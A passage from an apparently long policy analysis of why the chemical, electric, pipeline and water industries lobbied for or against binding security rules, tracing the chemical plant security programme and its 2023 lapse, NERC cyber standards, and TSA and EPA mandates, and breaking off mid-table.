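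To recognise bad faith, DHS would still have needed engineers who could tell a reasonable refusal from an excuse. Andress suggested comparing a plant with others of its kind, which works where many plants do the same job. Two-thirds of American oil refineries did not use hydrofluoric acid, a highly toxic chemical, so an official could fairly ask the others why they needed it. Many wastewater and drinking water plants had replaced chlorine gas with liquid bleach or ultraviolet light. Turner conceded that water treatment was a simple case, because it involved mixing but no chemical reactions. The comparison would be much less useful for a plant with a unique process, and DuPont alone ran thousands of different processes.

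The two sides also disagreed about what companies would do if left alone. Durbin said that safer processes often saved money in the long run, so companies had their own reasons to adopt them. But Andress, who had studied hundreds of water and wastewater plants, found that managers with daily problems to solve had little interest in disasters that seemed remote. Those who switched to safer processes had often done so because neighbours or local officials pressed them. The cost could be modest, as in Cleveland, which paid about $700,000 to convert one drinking water plant out of a capital improvements budget of several million dollars a year.

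Her evidence came from public utilities, which do not compete for customers and may respond differently from a chemical maker. DePasquale, who had worked with industrial plants that used chlorine, said that some had found it hard to justify a change on cost alone but went ahead once they considered security. His account supports Turner's argument that security rules could encourage safer technology without requiring it, if they made guarding dangerous chemicals expensive enough.

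ACC and its allies also insisted that safer technology was a matter of safety, not security. Poje (2005), a former member of the federal Chemical Safety Board, argued in *Improving the Management of Chemical Security* that the two were "linked inextricably". He cited the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, where water entered a tank of a highly toxic chemical. The operators had filled the tanks above the recommended level, and the plant's refrigeration unit and scrubber, which might have limited the release, were not operating. These conditions would have made the result just as bad whether the water got in through an accident or sabotage.

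Poje's argument is persuasive on that point, since an attacker can release only the chemicals a plant has on site. But it does not settle who should choose the plant's chemical process, because security officials who understand attackers might still make poor decisions about reactors.

Companies also had commercial reasons to resist a duty to change their processes. Unlike a fence, a new process may change the product's quality, disrupt suppliers or reveal proprietary technology, all of which Turner said an evaluation must consider. Such a duty could have cost some ACC members far more than others, so it would have been a poor way to level costs among them.

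Andress asked Congress to restrict new plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals in heavily populated areas. Established companies might have been expected to welcome this, since it would have made it harder for new competitors to build near their customers. Neither Durbin nor Turner asked for anything similar, which suggests that ACC did not want the law mainly as a barrier to entry.

The dispute continued when Collins and Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced their bill in December 2005. Collins had praised companies like ACC's members earlier that year for their voluntary work, but Gerard complained about the bill's environmental provisions. He probably meant inherently safer technology. In a July passage on that subject, Durbin had quoted a senator who did not want the law "burdened with extraneous issues". ACC had few objections to the idea of inspections and penalties, but it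 would not fully support a bill that might let officials judge its members' processes.

### Secrecy and liability

Turner explained how a new law could expose plants' weaknesses to the public, which ACC had said would be worse than having no law. DHS already protected information about critical infrastructure from disclosure, but only if companies submitted it voluntarily. A law that compelled them to submit the same information could have removed that protection. There was a good security reason to close this gap, but secrecy would also have kept neighbours from learning that a plant was badly guarded, and it might have kept useful evidence from people suing after an attack. Neither Turner nor Durbin mentioned these effects.

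Neither of them asked for immunity from lawsuits. Turner did say that companies could not "fully defend against military-style assaults" and that these were the government's responsibility. A rule that drew this line might have helped a company argue in court that it had taken reasonable care, but she presented the line as a division of work between government and industry.

In 2001 Webber had asked for a narrower legal protection that would let companies share security information with one another and with the government without breaking antitrust law or exposing the information to freedom of information requests. He also opposed criminal responsibility for attacks. Both positions suggest that ACC worried about new legal risks, but neither amounts to a request to take away victims' right to sue.

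DePasquale's testimony is the most direct evidence that liability influenced ACC. He said the association avoided detailed standards partly because it feared members would balk, and partly because breaking a standard "would have legal implications". If he was right, fear of lawsuits helped keep the Security Code vague. The same fear would have given companies a reason to be wary of a federal law, since courts in many states can treat the breach of a safety law as negligence. It would also have led them to prefer broad goals over detailed requirements, because a company is less likely to break a rule that lets it choose its own methods. Durbin's stated reason for wanting flexible rules, however, was that predictable protections could help terrorists plan an attack.

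The evidence that ACC sought the law for liability protection is weak. Cilluffo made the clearest case for that protection, but he did not speak for the industry. Congress had also already created the benefit he described with the SAFETY Act in 2002, so chemical companies did not need a new security law to get it. There is better evidence that ACC tried to keep the law from creating new liabilities.

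### What Section 550 granted

Congress did not pass the Collins and Lieberman bill, but in October 2006 it put a short chemical security provision, Section 550, into the annual DHS spending act. DHS had to issue rules within six months, and its authority would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. The provision gave ACC and DuPont most of what they had requested in 2005.

| Request in 2005 | Section 550 |
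|---|---|
| DHS in charge, with power to inspect and enforce | DHS approves security plans, inspects plants, and can seek fines or order a plant to close until it complies |
| Rules in proportion to risk, with a choice of methods | The rules apply to plants that DHS considers high-risk; companies choose their own combination of measures |
| Credit for the Security Code | DHS may accept a private programme that meets the law's requirements, but does not have to |
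| No official control over safer technology | DHS may not reject a plan because it includes or lacks a particular measure |
| Secrecy for information about plants | The same protection that applies under the port security law |
| Coast Guard to keep the plants it already regulated | Those plants are exempt |
| A national programme instead of a patchwork | No mention of state law |

The match does not prove that ACC's lobbying produced these terms. Stephan, the DHS official, had told Congress before ACC's July testimony that he wanted standards based on risk and performance, and Durbin presented several of ACC's requests as agreement with Stephan. DHS had its own reasons to want a flexible law, since it had little experience regulating chemical plants. People outside the industry, including Falkenrath, also supported secrecy.

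The ban on requiring particular measures is better evidence of industry influence, because Markey and Andress had argued for the opposite on safer technology. The ban also went further than Durbin's stated objection, which was to official review of chemical processes. Under Section 550, DHS could not even insist on a specific fence, camera or guard, though DePasquale had wanted strong barriers and armed guards at the most dangerous plants. DHS could still reject a plan that failed to meet its overall standards, but it had to let the company decide how to fix the problem.

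The law only partly served ACC's interest in levelling costs. It covered high-risk plants whether or not their owners belonged to ACC, and it left low-risk fertilizer dealers alone. But it exempted drinking water systems and wastewater treatment works, where Andress had found both large stocks of chlorine gas and affordable substitutes for it. Few of these facilities competed with chemical makers, so the exemption would not have put ACC's members at a disadvantage in the market. It did leave them exposed to the public reaction if terrorists released chlorine from a city's water plant.

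Section 550 allowed only DHS to sue to enforce its requirements, so neighbours who believed a plant was breaking them could not ask a court to make it comply. The section did not give companies immunity from lawsuits by victims of an attack.

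## What the industries did once the rules were binding, 2006 to 2026

A trade body that wants its members' competitors to bear the same costs should defend enforcement of a rule for as long as its members are paying to follow it. ACC had to take a position on enforcement repeatedly, because Congress gave the chemical programme only temporary authority. Congress extended that authority four times, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*, and let it lapse in July 2023. The electric reliability law has no expiry date, so the best evidence of the utilities' position is how they acted when others proposed to change who wrote the rules.

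### The dispute over stricter state rules

Businesses lobbied over the chemical law, paying 215 lobbyists between $16.4 million and $74.5 million to work on plant security in 2006, according to a Greenpeace count that CBS News reported. The estimate is rough, and it combines ACC with the American Petroleum Institute, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and individual companies, which may have wanted different things.

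Section 550 did not mention state law, so DHS had to decide whether its rules would override state ones. The department proposed a regulation that would have overridden New Jersey's chemical security rules. In February 2007 the state's two senators and Representative Frank Pallone objected, as Pallone's office announced in *Lautenberg, Pallone, Menendez Blast Proposal to Block NJ's Chemical Security Regulations* (2007). DHS still claimed authority to preempt state programmes in its final regulations that April, according to OMB Watch's *Setback on Chemical Security*.

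Congress then overruled the department. Senator Frank Lautenberg added language to a homeland security spending bill that allowed states to pass their own chemical security laws, including stricter ones. The co-chairs of the September 11 Commission and the national associations of governors and state legislatures supported him. ACC "strongly opposed" the language, according to Insurance Journal (2008).

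This is the clearest evidence that ACC wanted a federal ceiling. In 2005 it had complained about a patchwork of state rules, but it had also backed state laws that resembled its own Code. New Jersey's rules differed from the Code by making some plants review whether they could use inherently safer technology.

ACC kept supporting the federal programme after it lost the dispute over preemption. In March 2008 Gerard, still ACC's president, welcomed a House committee's bill as a first step towards a permanent federal framework (statement printed in PCI Magazine, 2008). ACC may still have wanted preemption, since a permanent law would have given it another chance to win a federal ceiling on state rules. But if preemption had been its main purpose, it would have had little use for federal rules that merely added to New Jersey's. Its support therefore suggests that it had other reasons to want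 the programme.

### Renewal on the existing terms

Gerard objected to the 2008 bill mainly because it would have put DHS "in the position of mandating changes to chemical processes and products". ACC had made the same objection in 2005, and it shaped what ACC asked for next. In 2010 ACC endorsed a bill by Senator Collins to extend CFATS, saying DHS needed time to carry out the programme fully. An extension would also have kept the clause that stopped DHS from insisting on any particular measure, so ACC was defending both the enforcement of the rules and the limits on them.

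ACC argued that the existing rules already made plants safer without such a power. By March 2010 DHS had reviewed nearly 38,000 initial submissions and told more than 7,000 facilities that they were high-risk. The number of high-risk facilities had since fallen by nearly 1,000, which ACC attributed largely to plants voluntarily reducing or ending their use of hazardous chemicals, Chemical Online reported. This supports the argument DuPont's Turner made in 2005 that risk-based rules would encourage safer technology without requiring it. But a plant can also leave the high-risk category by storing less and taking more deliveries, which was ACC's own example of a change that only moves the danger elsewhere.

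A 2014 law authorised the programme for four years, and Congress later extended it by 15 months. In 2019 ACC asked for a longer authorisation. Scott Whelchel, Dow's chief security officer, told a House subcommittee that companies needed a stable programme to plan their security investments (*Written Testimony by Scott Whelchel on behalf of the American Chemistry Council*, 2019). He also wanted DHS to tell plant managers which specific threats had put their sites in a given tier.

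Whelchel did not want DHS to take on safety or labour requirements, which he said other agencies already covered, or to disclose information about plants' security to anyone without a need to know. He also opposed a plan to check more workers against the federal terrorist watchlist. DHS had begun with about 240 plants in the two highest tiers and was extending the checks to more than 3,000 others. He thought the benefit at these lower-risk plants was "minimal at best" and warned that thieves might steal the workers' personal details.

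Whelchel also asked for a "regulatory recognition program", under which DHS would reward companies in schemes such as Responsible Care with regulatory incentives and concentrate its efforts where they were most needed. He said members of established schemes outperformed their peers. The studies of Responsible Care only partly support this claim, and none measured security.

This request went a little beyond Durbin's in 2005, which was for DHS to give members credit for work they had already done. Whelchel wanted members to have an advantage in the future. If that meant fewer inspections, non-members would have borne more of the burden of enforcement. He did not say what the incentives should be, so it is hard to tell whether he meant to equalize costs between members and non-members or to make them lower for members.

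ACC's figures for its members' security spending suggest that the rule required substantial spending. Members had spent nearly $3 billion by October 2006, according to Security Magazine's *Post 9/11 Chemical Security* (2006), and more than $23 billion by September 2019, according to Whelchel. That is about $0.6 billion a year in the five years before CFATS and about $1.5 billion a year afterwards. By 2021 ACC put the total at $27 billion.

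These are the industry's own totals, ACC's membership changed, and companies would probably have spent more on computer security even without CFATS. Still, ACC was asking Congress to extend the programme even though its members' costs had more than doubled. If ACC had wanted a law only to calm the public after September 2001, it could have let the programme lapse at one of its expiry dates.

### The lapse of July 2023

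In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew CFATS for two years. Senator Gary Peters brought a similar bill to the Senate floor the day before the programme was due to expire, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it, according to C&EN's *US chemical plant security law expires in Senate dispute*. Paul said he supported standards against terrorism but would leave the details to companies, which had a "self-incentive to protect their investment". He also wanted a system for checking whether the bill duplicated existing laws.

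The lapse freed about 3,200 high-risk facilities from federal inspection. Paul predicted that "nobody will notice". He asked whether companies were going to tear down their fences and razor wire, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. He was probably right that they would keep their fences, which cost little to maintain. But guards, training and software updates cost money every year, and a company can cut them without anyone outside noticing.

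During the lapse, ACC's members still had to follow the Security Code, while companies outside ACC could drop whatever precautions DHS had made them adopt. The lapse was therefore a good test of whether ACC wanted its members' competitors to bear similar costs. ACC asked Congress to restore the programme immediately, and in November it repeated the request in an article it paid for, *Congress must act on chemical security before terrorists do* (2023). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) also sent a letter urging the Senate to pass the House bill, H.R. 4470.

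In January 2024 the American Chemistry Council (ACC) published a survey of its members, *Restoring National Chemical Security Program Vital to Combating Terrorism*, which reported that 96 percent of the companies wanted CFATS back. ACC did not say how many had replied, and companies that disliked the rule may have been less likely to answer. But an association does not usually publicise a wish for more regulation unless most of its members share it. Chris Jahn, ACC's president, said that he spent "a good portion" of his working day resisting federal overreach and that CFATS was a unique case (Chemistry World's *Six month gap in vetting people with access to high-risk chemicals* (2024)).

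Of the members surveyed, 92 percent also said DHS had helped them design or improve their security plans, and 75 percent said it was important to be able to check workers against the terrorist watchlist. More than half had no other adequate way to vet people for security threats. Neither the survey's published results nor Jahn's comments on them mentioned competitors who had cut their spending since the lapse.

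CFATS had therefore given its supporters a benefit that was barely visible in 2005. It provided services that companies could not buy, because only the government holds the watchlist. A company can want such services even if all its competitors are careful.

The inspectors were also useful as advisers. For *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, the federal government's auditors at GAO interviewed representatives of three trade associations and six companies. The representatives said that their long-standing contacts at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that ran the programme, knew their plants well. They said they had been able to discuss weaknesses candidly with these officials without fear of punishment.

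Such candour may have improved security, because an official who hears about a problem can help to fix it, and CISA said that more than a third of its inspections found at least one gap. But the free-riding theory predicts that companies will ask for strict enforcement, and companies that value inspectors partly because they feel safe from sanctions are not doing that. The interviews covered a small, selected group, so they cannot show how CISA treated companies that resisted.

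It is unclear how much security deteriorated after the lapse. CISA estimated in HSToday's *CFATS Expiration* that hundreds of gaps had gone unidentified within a few months, but it assumed that the inspections it could no longer make would have found problems at the usual rate. By June 2026 CISA had not assessed the effect on the industry's security. A CISA official quoted by 3E (2024) said some companies kept to the programme's practices after the lapse. ACC's warnings about careless companies remain plausible, but nobody has shown how many became careless.

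### Whether states moved in

ACC had also warned that the lapse could lead to a patchwork of federal and state rules, and most companies in its survey preferred federal regulation to state programmes. Defensive preemption predicts this reaction, but it also predicts that interest in a federal law will depend on what the states do.

Since 18 July 2024, Nebraska has required plants that CFATS previously covered to use ChemLock, CISA's otherwise voluntary programme of free security advice, according to the Nebraska Emergency Management Agency's *Nebraska Chemical Facility Security Standards*. The law gives way to the federal standards if Congress restores them, as FindLaw's *Nebraska Revised Statutes* shows, so Nebraska's legislators were filling a gap and had no evident wish to compete with the federal government.

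The obligation soon weakened in practice. CISA had 214 people working on chemical security in September 2024 and 52 a year later, not counting staff on leave before their departure. It stopped most of ChemLock's on-site assessments. A Nebraska plant must still use ChemLock, but the programme now offers less, and the burden is lighter than ACC had feared. Chemical makers had also operated for years under both CFATS and New Jersey's rules, which had existed since 2005.

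### Compliance costs and small companies

Paul's strongest objection to CFATS was that national rules favour large companies and keep small ones out of the market. In effect, he was accusing the rule's supporters of raising their rivals' costs. To test this, one would want to know what the rule cost companies of different sizes, but the best-known figure is a total. Gerard said in 2008 that DHS expected facilities to need more than $8 billion in additional security to meet the standards. (ACC's later figure of $8 billion, from 2010, was what its own members said they had spent over a decade.)

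If DHS's estimate covered the roughly 7,000 facilities it had classed as high-risk by March 2010, the average would be a little over $1.1 million per facility. This average is only a rough guide, because many of those classifications were preliminary and plants in higher tiers had to do more.

DHS regulated each site according to the danger it posed, whatever the size of its owner. Two plants that held the same dangerous chemical could therefore face similar costs regardless of their sales, so Paul was right that a rule of this kind can burden small businesses more.

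Other features of the programme worked against that effect. A large company with ten high-risk sites had to secure all ten, while most sites that handled hazardous chemicals did not have to follow the standards. In 2023 CISA classed only about 7 percent of the country's 45,000 such facilities as high-risk. Companies could also choose their own methods. Jensen, ACC's spokesman, described this flexibility as one of the programme's strengths, which would be surprising from a lobby hoping to burden small rivals.

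Small companies' own views are better evidence. The Alliance for Chemical Distribution (ACD) represents businesses that store and resell chemicals, and its president, Eric Byer, said 98 percent of its members met the government's definition of a small business. ACD campaigned for renewal alongside ACC. Byer said small businesses do not normally sit there saying "we want to be regulated". He valued the CISA staff his members could call with questions. Small companies may have needed this help more than Dow did because they could not afford their own specialists.

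Byer's support does not fully answer Paul, who also worried about companies that had yet to enter the market. ACD's members had already paid to comply and might have been happy for newcomers to face the same expense, but nothing in their campaign points to this motive. ACC's 2019 request to exempt lower-risk plants from watchlist checks also counts against the idea that it wanted to burden small competitors, although many of those plants may have belonged to its own members.

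The evidence therefore fits levelling costs better than raising rivals' costs, but it fits neither especially well. Small companies supported the rule, and its requirements depended on the level of danger. But neither ACC nor ACD gave examples of careful companies losing business to careless ones, which would be needed to show that they wanted to level costs for competitive reasons. Members who feared a disaster at another company would also have had reason to support the programme.

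### A smaller request by 2026

ACC kept calling for the programme's return for at least two years after the lapse. In September 2024 it and ACD met DHS officials to promote CFATS, and Jahn again called on Congress to restore it. In *America Can't Afford Chemical Security Gaps*, Jahn (2025) admitted that private programmes, the best-known of which ACC runs, could not fill the gap alone, "no matter how well-intentioned". Representative Laurel Lee, who had sponsored the House bill, also tried to restore CFATS through the annual defence bill, according to 3E.

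The association had narrowed its request by November 2026. That month the authorities found a bomb at an ethanol plant in Peoria, Illinois, and evacuated about 5,000 people. A grand jury indicted a man for threatening the plant, and news reports identified him as an employee. When a reporter asked whether Congress should revisit CFATS, Jensen called the question "complicated to answer since so much time has passed", according to Chemical Processing's *BioUrja Employee Indicted After Bomb Found at Illinois Plant* (2026). He pointed instead to an ACC blog post that asked DHS to consider restoring access to federal personnel checks.

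GAO had recommended this in September 2026, after CISA and the trade associations and companies it interviewed all named the loss of watchlist checks as the most serious problem since the lapse. The associations were ACC, ACD and the American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, which represents refiners and petrochemical makers. A spokesman for those companies had urged Congress in 2005 to leave security alone.

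The agreement on watchlist checks is surprising because ACC had argued in 2019 that they were of little use at most plants. DHS extended them anyway, and by 2023 it was continuously checking about 500,000 people. It found 13 on the watchlist, or about one in 38,000. Companies may have decided that the checks were worth having. They may also have found a free government service easier to defend than a set of obligations, since the checks cost CISA only about $500,000 a year, or roughly $1 per person.

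DHS rejected GAO's recommendation, saying that voluntary checks would raise legal, privacy and resource problems and that its existing advice to companies was enough. The department had earlier required these checks over ACC's objections, but now refused them to companies that asked.

ACC may reasonably have settled for this smaller request because it was what it could get, after Congress had failed to act for three years and the inspectors had left. But its motive for wanting the rule may also have weakened. If members had been losing business to competitors who had abandoned their precautions, three years without the rule should have made ACC more eager to restore it. A fear of strict state laws would have faded as few states acted.

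From 2006 to 2026, the American Chemistry Council (ACC) supported binding rules when companies could choose how to meet them and resisted rules that gave officials a say in chemical processes. In 2017 the EPA required some plants to analyse safer technologies as part of its accident prevention rules, then withdrew the requirement in 2019 under a new administration, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026). The Biden administration rewrote the rules, and in February 2026 the EPA proposed to change them again. ACC praised the proposal as "data-driven" and "performance-focused" in *ACC Welcomes Chemical Safety Proposal* (2026).

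### Utilities and the power to write cyber rules

Electric utilities had obtained enforceable rules while keeping control of the drafting, and their first cybersecurity standards let companies limit their own obligations. The standards allowed a company to rely on "reasonable business judgment" in deciding how to comply, wording that FERC told NERC to remove when it approved the standards in January 2008. The standards also let each company decide which of its assets were critical, and therefore which ones the rules protected.

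Many companies decided they had no critical assets. In April 2009 Michael Assante, NERC's chief security officer, told the industry that only 31 percent of the companies answering a survey had identified even one. Some small utilities may have been right, but Assante asked companies to look again, this time assuming an asset was critical until they could show otherwise. Later versions of the standards replaced the companies' judgment with fixed criteria. They also sorted computer systems by the harm their failure could do and set the lightest requirements for the lowest category, which limited the cost to small utilities.

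Many utilities that had campaigned for enforcement used their discretion to stay outside the cyber rules, which counts against the idea that utilities wanted strict rules for everyone. But they had campaigned for rules against blackouts and deliberate overloading of the grid, and cyberattacks were a late addition to the law. A utility might have wanted its neighbour to respect the limits on a power line without wanting an auditor to inspect its own computers.

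FERC officials told Congress that NERC's process for writing standards was too slow and too open for urgent threats, because industry volunteers drafted them in public and then voted on them. Several bills between 2009 and 2015 would have given FERC or another agency more direct power. In 2010 the House passed one that would have let FERC itself act against cyber threats and weaknesses, but the Senate did not pass it.

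NERC and the utilities' associations accepted emergency federal orders in response to an imminent threat, but they wanted NERC to keep writing the lasting standards. Cook had argued for this in 2001 on the grounds that the industry had the engineers and Canada shared the grid.

The industry's ballots caused a separate dispute. In March 2010 FERC ordered NERC to change its procedures so that a vote could not block a standard FERC had told it to develop. Customers as well as utilities complained that FERC was overriding NERC's ballots, so the complaint cannot have been only an attempt by utilities to escape supervision. Customers pay for standards through their bills and had votes of their own to lose.

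In April 2013, gunmen fired on a substation near San Jose, California, and damaged its transformers. The attack tested FERC's argument about speed. In March 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a physical security standard, and NERC met the deadline. The industry kept its role in writing standards by showing that it could work quickly under orders, although the order came almost a year after the attack.

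Congress settled much of the argument in December 2015 with a transport law, the Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act. The act lets the Secretary of Energy order utilities to take emergency measures once the President declares a grid security emergency. It did not give FERC the power to write cybersecurity standards. This was close to the division of powers that NERC and the utilities had wanted, although many earlier bills would have given the emergency power to a different official.

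The same law gave utilities some liability protection that Section 215 had lacked. If obeying an emergency order makes a company break a reliability standard or another rule under the Federal Power Act, the breach does not count as a violation. Courts need not dismiss a case against a company that acted with gross negligence. The law also protects companies that share certain security information with the government and one another, and it lets FERC arrange for utilities to recover the cost of emergency measures.

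This protection applies only when the government has told a company what to do, and it is useful because an order to disconnect a line could force a utility to break the rules it normally follows. It gives a utility no general defence against customers who sue over a blackout caused by its own poor security. It also came ten years after Congress made reliability standards enforceable, so it cannot explain why utilities asked for that law, though it may explain why they were willing to accept emergency orders.

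## Pipelines and drinking water: two comparison cases, 2002 to 2026

The chemical and electric industries attract attention because they asked for binding rules, which makes them a poor guide to why industries ask. Someone who studies only cases with the same outcome cannot tell which of their common features produced it, a problem researchers call selecting on the dependent variable. For example, ACC's members had paid for a voluntary code before ACC sought a law, so the spending looks like a cause. If companies in other industries spent heavily on voluntary security and never wanted a law, the spending cannot be the whole explanation. Comparing AI developers with the chemical and electric industries alone would have the same problem.

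Five conditions stand out in the history of the two industries:

- **Visible free riders:** Companies that take precautions can see which others do not.
- **State laws:** States have passed, or may soon pass, rules that conflict or that go further than the industry wants.
- **A code already paid for:** Companies have spent money on voluntary measures and want a law to recognise them.
- **An imminent stricter rule:** The industry expects regulation on worse terms if it does nothing.
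- **A chance to write the rules:** The law would let the industry draft its own obligations or choose how to meet them.

Pipelines and drinking water are useful comparisons because attackers could do great harm through either. The pipeline associations resisted security mandates for years, while the main drinking water association fought one in court and later endorsed another.

### Pipelines under voluntary guidelines

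After September 2001, Congress gave the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) authority over pipeline security. TSA issued guidelines that operators could ignore without penalty. A 2007 law directed it to write and enforce regulations if it thought them appropriate, but it wrote none, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Security*. For about fourteen years, TSA could have imposed binding rules on operators and chose not to.

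Their trade associations defended this arrangement. In 2018, one week after TSA updated its guidelines, the board of the Interstate Natural Gas Association of America (INGAA) adopted security commitments (INGAA, 2018). Gagliostro (2019), in *Securing U.S. Surface Transportation from Cyber Attacks*, told a House hearing that all 28 INGAA members, which ran about 200,000 miles of pipeline, had committed to following the guidelines. She asked Congress to give TSA more staff and cybersecurity expertise. She did not ask for a mandate, although a code like INGAA's was one of the things that had preceded ACC's request for one.

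The American Gas Association, which represents more than 200 local gas companies, opposed mandatory standards. In comments to FERC (American Gas Association, 2019), it argued that threats change faster than anyone can write standards, and that a strict rule would encourage companies to comply passively instead of staying alert. It also said that utilities differ too much for one rule. For example, a private microwave network for controlling equipment might suit a company with large markets and favourable terrain but be a poor use of money for a small, isolated one.

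These are good arguments against detailed standards but weaker ones against any mandate. Chemical makers had raised similar concerns in 2005, and Congress responded with a law that let companies choose their own methods. AGA could have asked for a similar law.

One reason it did not may be that a pipeline company had less to fear from another company's carelessness than an electric utility did. Gas travels at only 15 to 20 miles an hour, AGA said, so operators have time to adjust when something goes wrong. Careful operators also could not easily identify careless ones. TSA did not track who had adopted its guidelines, and critics said companies applied them unevenly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). By 2019 TSA had reviewed 44 of the 53 companies that ran the 100 most important systems, but those reviews were voluntary too.

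INGAA also said that recovering from an incident costs far more than preventing one. A company that bears the whole cost of recovery needs no law to make it careful and has little reason to worry about rivals who skimp on security, but customers would bear some of the cost. The Industrial Energy Consumers of America, which represents chemical makers and other large gas users, called pipelines the "weak link" in the country's energy infrastructure, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IECA seeks congressional hearings to toughen gas pipeline security* (2018). It later asked Congress for enforceable national standards like NERC's, the Washington Examiner's *Fight brewing over pipeline security* reported. These customers wanted pipeline companies to guard against a loss that the customers themselves would suffer, and they had no competitors whose security costs they needed to bring in line with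 their own.

AGA itself asked for money and protection of information. It wanted states to let gas utilities recover security spending from customers without waiting for a full rate review, and it suggested tax credits and a government-backed certificate that might lower insurance premiums. It objected to tying cost recovery to mandatory standards, because that would penalise companies that had acted early. It also asked federal agencies to respect the differing duties that states place on gas utilities, rather than to preempt state rules.

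The threat of a stricter rule was real but distant. NERC officials had floated extending mandatory security rules to gas utilities, because power stations increasingly depended on gas. Sobczak (2019) reported in *Battle lines form over pipeline cyberthreat* that AGA, INGAA and the American Petroleum Institute pushed back. The gas industry generally preferred to stay with TSA, which had six full-time employees for pipeline security. A House bill meant to strengthen TSA's role had an amendment that, according to its sponsor, would reaffirm that certain risk assessments were voluntary. Legal and industry sources told Sobczak that some operators were nonetheless improving their defences, partly to ease the move to mandatory oversight if it came. The prospect of a rule therefore affected some companies' security spending before it affected their associations' lobbying.

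### After the Colonial Pipeline attack

In May 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline led to a week-long shutdown of 5,500 miles of petroleum pipelines serving the East Coast. Later that month TSA used its emergency powers to issue a directive requiring critical pipeline operators to report cyber incidents, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and assess their weaknesses. According to TSA, a second directive on 19 July required specific protective measures.

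AGA's position had already changed. The week before the first directive, its board resolved to support "reasonable" cybersecurity regulation, according to the American Gas Association's *AGA Supports Intent of TSA Cybersecurity Regulations*. In AGA's view, reasonable rules would reflect risk, let operators change their methods and align with the gas industry's existing guidelines. AGA then supported the directive's "intent".

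Colonial carried petroleum products and AGA's members distribute gas, so the association changed its position after an attack on a company in a neighbouring industry, as Barnett and King's theory of shared reputation would predict. But AGA may also have seen that a federal rule was coming and wanted to influence it. The attack and the threat of regulation came in the same month, so the resolution fits either explanation.

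The directives were temporary, and in November 2024 TSA proposed a permanent rule. It would cover about 293 transport operators, including 115 pipeline systems, and cost an estimated $2.14 billion over ten years. High-risk operators would have to evaluate their cybersecurity every year, carry out a plan approved by TSA and schedule regular assessments. TSA (2024) said the proposal built on its collaboration with industry.

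The American Gas Association (AGA, 2025) objected to much of the detail, saying the proposal was too prescriptive, extended too far and underestimated costs. It objected most firmly to TSA collecting sensitive security information in one place, which it called "an enticing target for malicious actors". In *AGA's Kimberly Denbow Testifies to Congress on TSA Rule*, the association said it had worked with TSA on "outcome-focused approaches" to regulation. AGA thus took roughly the position ACC had held in 2005, accepting a mandate but resisting official control over methods and exposure of plants' weaknesses. ACC, however, had taken that position before any general federal rule bound its members, while AGA took it only when such a rule was imminent.

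TSA had not finished the rule by June 2026, and the Congressional Research Service thought that the Trump administration's orders to reduce regulatory burdens could delay it. The rule was not on the White House's list of rules under review in late October 2026 (*Executive Order Review Search Results*). The list did include a separate CISA rule on reporting cyber incidents, which would apply to many pipeline and water companies. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. Meanwhile, pipeline operators remain bound by the directives, which TSA has repeatedly renewed. A notice described by Congress.wiki (2026) provided for the mandatory requirements to continue.

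### Drinking water

In March 2023 the EPA told states to check the cybersecurity of public water systems during sanitary surveys, the periodic audits of whether a system can supply safe water. It issued the requirement as a memorandum interpreting existing rules, so it did not have to invite public comment first.

Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa asked a federal appeals court to strike down the EPA's cybersecurity requirement. They argued that it forced states to impose "new and burdensome" mandates on water systems (Mitchell, *Three states sue to block EPA from applying new cyber requirements*, 2023). The American Water Works Association (AWWA) called the EPA's approach "not only unwise, but legally flawed" and said it would seek to join the case (AWWA, 2023). The National Rural Water Association joined too. The court suspended the requirement in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October but still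 encouraged states to review cybersecurity voluntarily (ASDWA, *EPA Withdraws Memorandum Requiring Cybersecurity Assessments in Sanitary Surveys*, 2023).

The associations objected partly because, they said, the EPA had bypassed both public consultation and the process Congress had set up for water systems' cybersecurity. They also feared that the surveys' public notification requirements would reveal weaknesses to attackers, according to Industrial Cyber's *EPA withdraws controversial cybersecurity memorandum amid legal battle with states, water associations*. AMWA, the association of large public water agencies, likewise warned that the plan could expose sensitive information without improving security.

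Cost also mattered to AWWA, which said it had sought the suspension so that members would not have to make expensive changes before the court ruled. Its chief executive said that AWWA strongly supported better cybersecurity but that sanitary surveys were "not the right tool for the job". An opponent of all regulation might have said the same, so a better test of AWWA's position is whether it supported any other binding rule.

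In April 2025, Representative Rick Crawford introduced H.R. 2594, which AWWA (2025) strongly supported. The bill would have an independent, non-federal organisation write cybersecurity requirements for the water sector under the EPA's oversight, much as NERC writes reliability standards under FERC's. It would cover community water systems serving at least 3,300 people (U.S. House of Representatives, *H.R. 2594*, 2025). The organisation could impose penalties of up to $25,000 a day, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2594 (119th) Bill Overview*. AWWA was therefore willing to have its members fined, provided that the EPA did not write the rules.

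AWWA's support came eighteen months after the EPA had withdrawn its requirement, so AWWA was not trying to head off a rule that was about to take effect, though it may have expected the EPA to try again. Supporting the bill has cost water utilities nothing so far. An earlier version, H.R. 7922, did not become law in the previous Congress, according to LegiPlex's *US Congress House Bill HB2594*, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2594 (119th) Congressional Activities* shows that the new one was still in committee in August 2026. AWWA has also asked Congress for training and grants, which would help utilities whether or not the bill passes.

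Levelling costs among utilities is an unlikely motive here. Water utilities rarely compete for customers, and an attack on one town's treatment plant does not usually contaminate another's supply, so a utility gains little when a distant one buys better security, except perhaps in public confidence. Escaping state law is also an unlikely motive, since three states were AWWA's allies in court and PolicySoup warned that H.R. 2594 might conflict with state rules. The industry's main gain from the bill would be influence over what the requirements said.

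### Which conditions seem to matter

| Condition | Chemicals, 2005 | Electricity, about 2000 | Pipelines before May 2021 | Drinking water, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible free riders | Companies outside ACC, though many were not rivals | Yes, including deliberate violations | Hard to identify | Little sign |
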